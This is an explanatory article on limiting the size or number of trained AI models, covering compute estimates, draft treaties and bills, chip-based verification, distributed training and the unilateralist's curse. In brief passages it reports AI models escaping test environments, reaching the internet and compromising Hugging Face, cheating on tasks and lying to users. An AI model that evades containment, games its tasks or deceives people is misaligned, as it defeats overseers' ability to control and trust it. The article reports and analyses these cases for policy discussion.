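# Limiting the number or size of trained AI models as a safety measure

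## What is limited, and the argument in outline

Some AI safety proposals would ban training AI models beyond a certain size, and others would limit the number of models, training runs or developers. The proposals range from a draft treaty that would halt the training of larger models worldwide to laws that use size only to identify which models need testing. Critics reply that size and number are poor guides to danger. They think governments and developers should watch directly for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute substantially to severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon.

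### Training and running a model

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength set by a number called a parameter, or weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Training sets them automatically. The model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

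Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of general text. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field. The resulting model has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that Meta's own model could not yet follow instructions after pretraining. In post-training, developers make the model a better assistant by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to teach recent models to reason at length before they answer.

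Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by using the teacher's outputs as training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads existing abilities to weaker models, but it cannot improve the best ones because it needs a better model to copy.

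Inference means running a finished model, as when it answers a user's question. One answer takes far less computing than training did, but hundreds of millions of people may be asking questions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that the total computing used for inference can eventually exceed the amount the developer used for training. Some developers keep the model's parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

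### Counting training compute

"Size" in this dispute usually means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is different from the operations per second that chip makers use to describe a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

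For a standard language model, a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which adds four.

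Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example, because Meta published both of the numbers needed. (It dates from July 2024, and newer models have long overtaken it.) It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the total in Meta's own paper. A single A100 at full speed would need almost 4,000 years to do the work.

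Someone who knows nothing about the model can estimate a similar total from the hardware used to train it. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* let developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. In one example from the guidelines, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

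Models with similar parameter counts can require very different amounts of training compute. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters process any one token, and the compute formula counts only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, nearly as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Only 13 billion are active at a time, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of Llama's total.

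Second, people disagree about which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute when they wrote. The European Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributes to the largest models' abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that the developer then discards. It leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. It also tolerates an error of 30% in either direction, which is small compared with the tenfold steps in which most proposals set their limits.

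### Caps, trigger thresholds and permits

A cap forbids training beyond a set quantity. The clearest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that much compute. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

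A trigger threshold lets a developer exceed the set quantity but attaches duties, such as testing the model or reporting to a regulator. Size only determines which models face these duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes this as a two-stage system, in which officials test every model above the threshold but restrict a model only if the results call for it. The European Union's AI Act sets a trigger threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold but not the US one.

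Under a permit system, a developer may go ahead only after an authority approves. The authority can consider any evidence, so approval need not depend on a model's size. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill of this kind. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development while a new federal department writes safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined a milder version in which the government could block models it judges unsafe after independent tests (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

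Real proposals mix these forms. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted works as a permit system for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, each of which must be approved and monitored, and it does not restrict smaller runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a cap that developers could later lift. Companies would observe common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour (*OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Business Times, 2026).

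A cap depends more heavily on the measurement than a trigger threshold does. Under a cap, the number alone determines whether training may go ahead, whereas under a trigger threshold a mistaken number leads to a needless test or a missed one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a stand-in for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, but that it can reasonably be used to select models for a closer look.

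### Models, runs, developers and copies

A limit on number could apply to at least four things: developers, model sizes, individual models or training runs. These counts differ for Llama 3. Meta, a single developer, released the family in three sizes, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists ten separate models, because most sizes came in two generations and each of those versions came with and without post-training. The number of training runs is different again, because a developer can turn one expensive pretraining run into many models by post-training the result in different ways, and Meta's open release lets outsiders make further variants.

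The fourth thing to count is running copies. A model is a file, and whoever has the file can run as many copies as their chips allow. A rule that allowed only one model in the world would still permit millions of copies to work at once. Existing law barely addresses running copies. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the compute thresholds now in force or proposed and finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference.

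### The harms at issue

Most of the argument concerns four kinds of harm. Two are forms of misuse, in which a person uses AI to do deliberate damage more effectively. In biology, the fear is that a model could help someone without specialist training make or improve a pathogen. In cybersecurity, the fear is that a model could find and exploit software weaknesses faster or more cheaply than human attackers can. The relevant quantity for both is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools available, such as textbooks and search engines.

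Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. It can happen without a malicious user. Small examples already exist. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists this alongside incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Scher and colleagues want a cap mainly because they fear the extreme case, in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity.

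AI in weapons means the use of AI to steer weapons, select targets or contribute to decisions to use force. This is separate from the misuse of AI to make a weapon. The operator is often an armed force that intends the system to act as it does, and the main concerns are mistaken targets and how much judgement is left to people.

### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on limits has four premises:

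1. Size does not closely track dangerous capability.
2. The number of models does not track exposure to harm.
3. Once capable AI is widely available, limits on new training leave much of the risk in place.
4. Developers and governments can monitor dangerous capabilities directly.

Therefore, monitoring should come first.

The premise about size rests on the several ways a model can gain ability without much extra training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists more efficient algorithms, longer reasoning at the time of use, and distillation, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which far outperformed the earlier GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after a small amount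 of training in reasoning. The same compute spent on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary business and academic work. It concludes that regulators cannot simply lower the threshold, because a limit low enough to block the campaigns would also disrupt much of the legitimate work.

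Exposure, the subject of the second premise, depends on who can use a model and for what. Three models open to a billion people may expose the public to more harm than three hundred used only inside a laboratory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly criticizes compute as a measure because it does not reflect how a model spreads through the economy.

The two sides partly agree on the third premise. Rodriguez (2026) offers it as a reassurance in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, saying that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using today's. The sceptic sees this as a problem, since anyone who can already do harm with today's models could still do so. How much risk remains depends on what "available" means. A company can filter or withdraw a service that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall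 an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, so a rule aimed at a fixed level of ability has to cover ever more firms and countries.

"Monitoring" in the fourth premise covers several activities. A developer can run capability evaluations, which test whether a model has a particular ability, and can strengthen safeguards when the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds based on such evaluations promising but warns of practical difficulties. A developer can also watch how people use the model. Governments can guard the physical steps that a weapon requires, whichever model gave the advice.

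The argument depends most on this last premise. Even if the other three are true and limits are a weak instrument, monitoring could be even weaker. A moderate version of the conclusion would give monitoring first claim on money and political effort and keep limits as a backstop, while a stronger version would drop limits altogether. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes unresolved disagreement among researchers. Some favour compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and some accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk.

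Defenders of limits answer that regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists, as Heim and Koessler stress. Evaluations, by contrast, "cannot account for every potential risk", as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts it. Defenders add that the gravest danger comes from models more capable than any now in use. A limit on new training could prevent or delay such models, they argue, even if it did nothing about existing ones.

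## The case for capping the size of training runs

Supporters of a cap point out that larger training runs have produced more capable models, with abilities that their developers could not fully predict. A developer has to plan the size of a run before starting it, so a government can apply a limit before the model exists. The largest runs also need thousands of scarce chips, housed in buildings that inspectors can find. Supporters conclude that governments should set the limit well below the point where they expect danger, because testing a finished model may reveal the danger too late.

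### Proposals since 2023

The first proposal to attract wide attention was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped, but *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the proposed Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, still quotes the request. The letter set no numerical limit and did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

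A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute but named no figure. He wanted governments to lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, give their militaries no exemption, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rule. The only exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out the idea as a treaty, which would ban training above an agreed level of compute and provide for negotiations to create an international agency to enforce the ban.

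MIRI's own draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would separately limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call these figures guesses that negotiators would have to revise. A closely related text on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, opens with the admission that its writers are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

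*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" paper of September 2025, is mostly about mechanisms for limiting compute. Its eight writers, one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, want hardware that enforces a set compute limit, a registry that tracks each chip from factory to user, and legal controls on production and export. They treat all three as necessary.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the US bill from Sanders and Casar, combines a cap with permits. Its pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* adds that the secretary of the new AI department could update the criteria through a "rolling threshold", so 10^25 would be a starting point. Roll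 Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and seek approval again before release. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who checks | What would lift it |
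|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody named, though the pause should be verifiable | At least six months, used to agree on safety rules |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Training above a ceiling that falls over time | Governments, which would track every AI chip sold | No condition; the ban is indefinite |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and post-training above 10^23 | US and Chinese inspectors, with a new technical body | Years of proven success in alignment research, plus controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
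| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | Training above a limit that experts revise | Devices on chips, chip registries and audits | The pause is meant to be temporary; experts can move the limit |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently; systems at 10^25 or above, during the pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules; charters follow |

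The permanent part of the Sanders and Casar bill defines the AI it covers by ability, and that definition has already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, the definition required an AI to exceed people in most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An AI that only matched people would have been covered by the first definition but probably isn't covered by the second.

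The bill also bans what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call lists a model's ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Read literally, the ban could cover models already in use, since Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current ones sometimes lie to their users. It also requires someone to test models for these abilities, a problem that a compute cap is supposed to avoid.

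According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the companion bills S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 were still in committee after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence.

### Compute as an early warning

A long record supports the premise that more compute brings more capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Epoch AI figures showing that the compute used for the largest models grew about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. In the last few of those years, models went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions.

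Researchers disagree more about whether new abilities arrive without warning. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that much of this suddenness came from the scoring, which gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. If they are right, forecasters could in principle predict new abilities, but they would still need to know which ones to measure. Nobody had a good way to score models on breaking out of a test environment before models started doing it.

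The case for a cap requires only that a much larger run be more likely than a small one to produce dangerous abilities, even if compute can't predict any particular ability. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit models by what they can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The objection is that compute is only one of the things that make models better. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed limit would admit stronger models each year. For this reason, the draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. Runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official whitelist, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The drafters think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work.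 But anyone who favors a compute limit because it is simple has to accept a second system of controls, on research, or expect the limit to weaken.

Another advantage of compute is that inspectors can check it before training begins, when there is no model yet to evaluate. Under the draft agreement, a developer would report every run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors could then compare the plan with the hardware.

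Developers can state a run's compute in advance, but a cap is only as reliable as the means of checking that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union and the Biden-era US rules relied on developers' own figures, and that neither they nor Britain had an independent technical way to confirm them. What counts as a single run is also open to dispute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were open-weight. Without the separate post-training limit, a developer could take one of these models and continue training it. Even with that limit, the draft caps each run separately, so a developer might try a series of runs that each stop just short of the cap. The inspector, who must approve anything above 10^22 FLOP, could refuse to allow this.

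### Stopping with room to spare

Defenders mainly argue that setting the limit too high is worse than setting it too low. A limit that is too low delays some useful models, while one that is too high may allow somebody to train a system that people cannot control.

Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for stopping early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and policing everyday use would be far more intrusive than policing large training runs. A model good enough to do AI research could also find more efficient algorithms, which would let developers make up for the hardware they were denied. Waiting to stop until a model fails a test runs both risks, and there are no tests for some dangers.

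The draft agreement sets its ceiling well below the training runs of the leading laboratories. The ceiling is about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters expected models below the ceiling to be safe with the algorithms of that time, but they admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The margin is therefore measured from the models of 2025, which had not caused a catastrophe, rather than from an estimate of where danger begins. This is a reasonable way to choose a cautious number, but it gives little help in judging whether 10^25 would have been just as safe, or whether 10^24 will be low enough by the time a treaty is in force.

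Arms control offers precedents for a numerical limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Those limits applied to the weapons themselves, and a 300-kiloton bomb does more damage than a 150-kiloton one. Training compute is a less direct measure of danger, because a model trained with twice the compute may or may not be more dangerous.

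Critics also argue that during a pause, chips would continue to accumulate and researchers would continue to have ideas, legally or not. When the cap ended or a country abandoned it, developers could make several years' progress at once, with less time to notice problems. The drafters accept part of this argument. Because their plan leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke the agreement might move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time that country needed to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of today's AI. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection.

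The value of the margin depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If humans permanently lose control, there may be no second attempt, so even a modest probability can justify a large sacrifice. The drafters use a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, which they say many experts consider about right. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand will find the same margin wasteful. The case is weaker for misuse, since harm can come in smaller amounts and governments can respond to early incidents. The drafters say humanity could probably survive the other catastrophes they list.

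### Verifying a limit through chips and data centres

A cap can be enforced only if large runs are hard to hide, which depends partly on how much hardware they need. The draft agreement measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, roughly what Meta achieved in training Llama 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 1,000 chips for a month. Those chips would cost about $30 million at the price the drafters give. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for the same time.

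The enforcement argument is therefore much stronger for high caps than for low ones. A site with 100,000 chips is a vast industrial project with its own power supply and a long record of orders, while one with 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Lowering the cap adds a safety margin but also gives inspectors many more sites to watch.

The draft agreement would therefore control nearly all the hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find these clusters, list them and move them to such facilities. It would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would each have to approve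 any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it began. Officials could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model's behaviour worried them.

Finding the undeclared chips is harder. The proposal would combine sales records, intelligence work, whistleblowers and power monitoring with surprise inspections. Its lower limit gives some protection, since 16 H100s running at the same 40% of peak speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

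Some of the technical tools already work. Cloud companies keep records of chip-hours and network traffic for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can use these kinds of records to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises the work.

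Power use is a good sign of a very large training run but not of one near the proposed cap. Based on its published size and training data, BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used around 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half of the draft agreement's ceiling. Its training drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 120 American homes, which would give an electricity company no reason to notice it.

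Meters built into chips would help enforce a cap because they could count operations wherever a chip was. H100s already contain activity counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner with access to the chip's control software could interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on in-person inspections of data centres.

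Nuclear inspection suggests that such a system can work well, but not perfectly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. That record would not be good enough by the drafters' own reasoning, because they regard a single superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war.

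### Training spread over many sites

To avoid the attention that one building with 1,000 chips might attract, a developer could use sixty buildings with 16 chips each. If the chips worked together without loss of efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in the same month. Each cluster would be small enough to stay outside a declared facility. The draft agreement treats chips as one cluster if a network joins them for a shared job, so this arrangement would be illegal, but it might not be detected.

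Until recently, slow connections made such a scheme impractical. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different batches of text and combine their corrections after every step, often within seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 144 gigabytes. That takes about 19 minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

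Newer methods exchange much less data. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts traffic about 500-fold, and compression can reduce it further. A limit on connection speed, which the draft agreement also uses to define a cluster, is much less effective when sites need to communicate so rarely.

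Two public projects show how far distributed training has advanced. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for that run. By March 2026 another group had trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The same formula gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly half of MIRI's proposed ceiling and well inside the range that would need approval.

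Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than the leading companies' largest runs, but had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the companies' runs. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years. Training over the internet will probably grow more slowly than that, because participants would have to contribute hundreds of thousands of chips, and training compute rose only eightfold in the sixteen months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

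A secret run would also be harder than these open ones, because the organisers could not recruit strangers in public and would have to buy about a thousand chips without alerting the officials who track sales. That would be difficult for a small group but not for a government, which could also easily afford the $30 million.

Large companies can also split a run across several data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini models in 2023. This does little to hide the work, because each site is enormous, but regulators must add up the compute across sites. A customer who rents from several cloud companies in different countries is harder to track, because each company sees only its own part of the run and no system yet combines their records.

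Distributed training undermines a low cap before a high one. Sixty small clusters are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, whereas 10^26 would take about 6,000. A government that wanted to stop only the very largest runs could therefore tolerate a lot of hidden small-scale training. MIRI's plan could tolerate much less, so MIRI wants to locate existing chips as well as track new ones.

### The costs that opponents see

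Trump objects that AI is a race with China and that whoever builds superintelligence first wins. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Landes reports a narrower criticism, that a pause in one country could give rivals an advantage without reducing the danger. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry have made the same point to Casar. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants tighter rules, called for "a more measured approach", though it praised the bill's sponsors.

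The cap would also burden people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. A company or university that wanted to train a model above the cap, even for medicine or self-driving cars, would need an exemption, which the draft agreement allows but either the United States or China could veto. Countries outside the agreement could not legitimately own large clusters. The drafters also acknowledge that their plan would give up America's technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors.

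Civil liberties are a further concern. The powers a government needs to find hidden chips and illegal research would also let it watch scientists and decide who may use advanced computing. Scher and colleagues accept that this could help authoritarian rulers, but argue that the present course is worse because an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people extraordinary power. That argument persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

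Defenders of an international cap largely accept the objection that rivals would catch up with a country that paused alone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race as a coordination problem, in which nobody gains from building machines that escape control but everyone wants the benefits of better AI. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. The Sanders and Casar bill directs the new department to seek international agreements, but its pause would begin immediately, even if no other country had joined.

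## Limiting the number of models, training runs or developers

A compute cap does not limit how many developers train models below it, how many models they produce, or how many copies of a model run at once. Some proposals would limit numbers rather than compute, usually by allowing only a few developers, or just one, to train the most powerful models. Their supporters worry that each extra developer is another organisation that could make a catastrophic mistake.

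### Developers

Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of making a disastrous decision, such as releasing a model it should have kept back, and that one developer's mistakes have no connection with another's. With N developers, the chance that at least one of them makes such a decision within the year is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^N

If each developer has an independent 1% chance per year, the combined yearly chance is about 4.9% with 5 developers and 18.2% with 20. Over ten years, those figures rise to 39% and 87%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real number. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers. With that many developers, the yearly chance would be about 11%.

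The formula assumes that failures are independent, but AI developers use similar training methods and data, and they hire one another's staff. If the whole 1% came from flaws that all developers shared, the yearly chance of a disaster would be 1% with twenty developers, the same as with one, though all twenty would fail together. If half of the 1% came from shared flaws and half from each developer's own mistakes, the chance would be about 3% with five developers and 10% with twenty.

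There is some evidence of shared flaws. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's AI systems, like OpenAI's, had escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. It adds that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Similar incidents can have separate causes, but when they occur at every major developer, the methods those developers share are an obvious possible cause. If those methods are the cause, cutting the number of developers would reduce the risk by less than the formula implies.

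The assumption also fails because competition can change the 1% itself. If a race pushed each of five developers from 1% to 4%, their combined yearly chance would be 18.5%, slightly worse than that of twenty careful ones. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, because each team has a reason to skimp on safety, and that more hostility between teams can also increase it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* describes a milder effect of competition. It attributes OpenAI's decision to use less training compute partly to time pressure from rivals, since Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. That decision wasn't reckless, but it shows that rivals can affect how a company trains its models.

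A short list of permitted developers would also leave many chips under others' control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that licensed only those five would still have to prevent anyone else from using the rest for a large training run.

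### The unilateralist's curse

The number of developers can matter even when every developer is careful and means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member takes the step if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Because all the estimates contain errors, the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group.

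One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

In the paper's mathematical model, the step has a true value of −1, so it is harmful. Each member's estimate differs from the true value by a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A member wrongly sees a benefit only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. With 16% in place of 1%, the earlier formula gives a chance of about 50% that at least one of four members acts, and about 97% with twenty, even if nobody in the group is biased or selfish.

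An AI developer faces this kind of decision when it considers publishing a model's parameters, which it cannot take back, or starting a training run that its rivals think too dangerous. Allowing fewer developers would make a mistaken decision less likely. Bostrom and colleagues instead propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member of a group should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. Members could pool their evidence, hold a vote, follow existing laws or demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of their mathematical model, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

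In a similar case from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium did not require any laboratory to close, and it held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

National laws solve less of the problem, because the country that takes the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it. A requirement that everyone agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block something useful. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, for example, either the United States or China could veto an exemption for a medical model.

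Critics have challenged how far the idea applies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action by all kinds of agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors could allow for it without even communicating, but doubt that people can manage the calculation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, though they suggest that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones. AI companies also differ from the agents in the theoretical model of the curse, who are all assumed to pursue the common good. A company also expects to make money from the AI model it releases, which gives it another reason to be optimistic.

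### A single project

The strictest limit on developers, short of a total ban, is to allow only one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else.

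*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual route. The United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, and eventually merge the remaining projects into it. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by a single country.

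The most concrete advantage is security, because a few shared sites should be easier to guard against foreign spies than the sites of a dozen separate companies. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Belfield also expected rising costs to shrink the field without any ban. He calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, but that it would need hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He accepted that his proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

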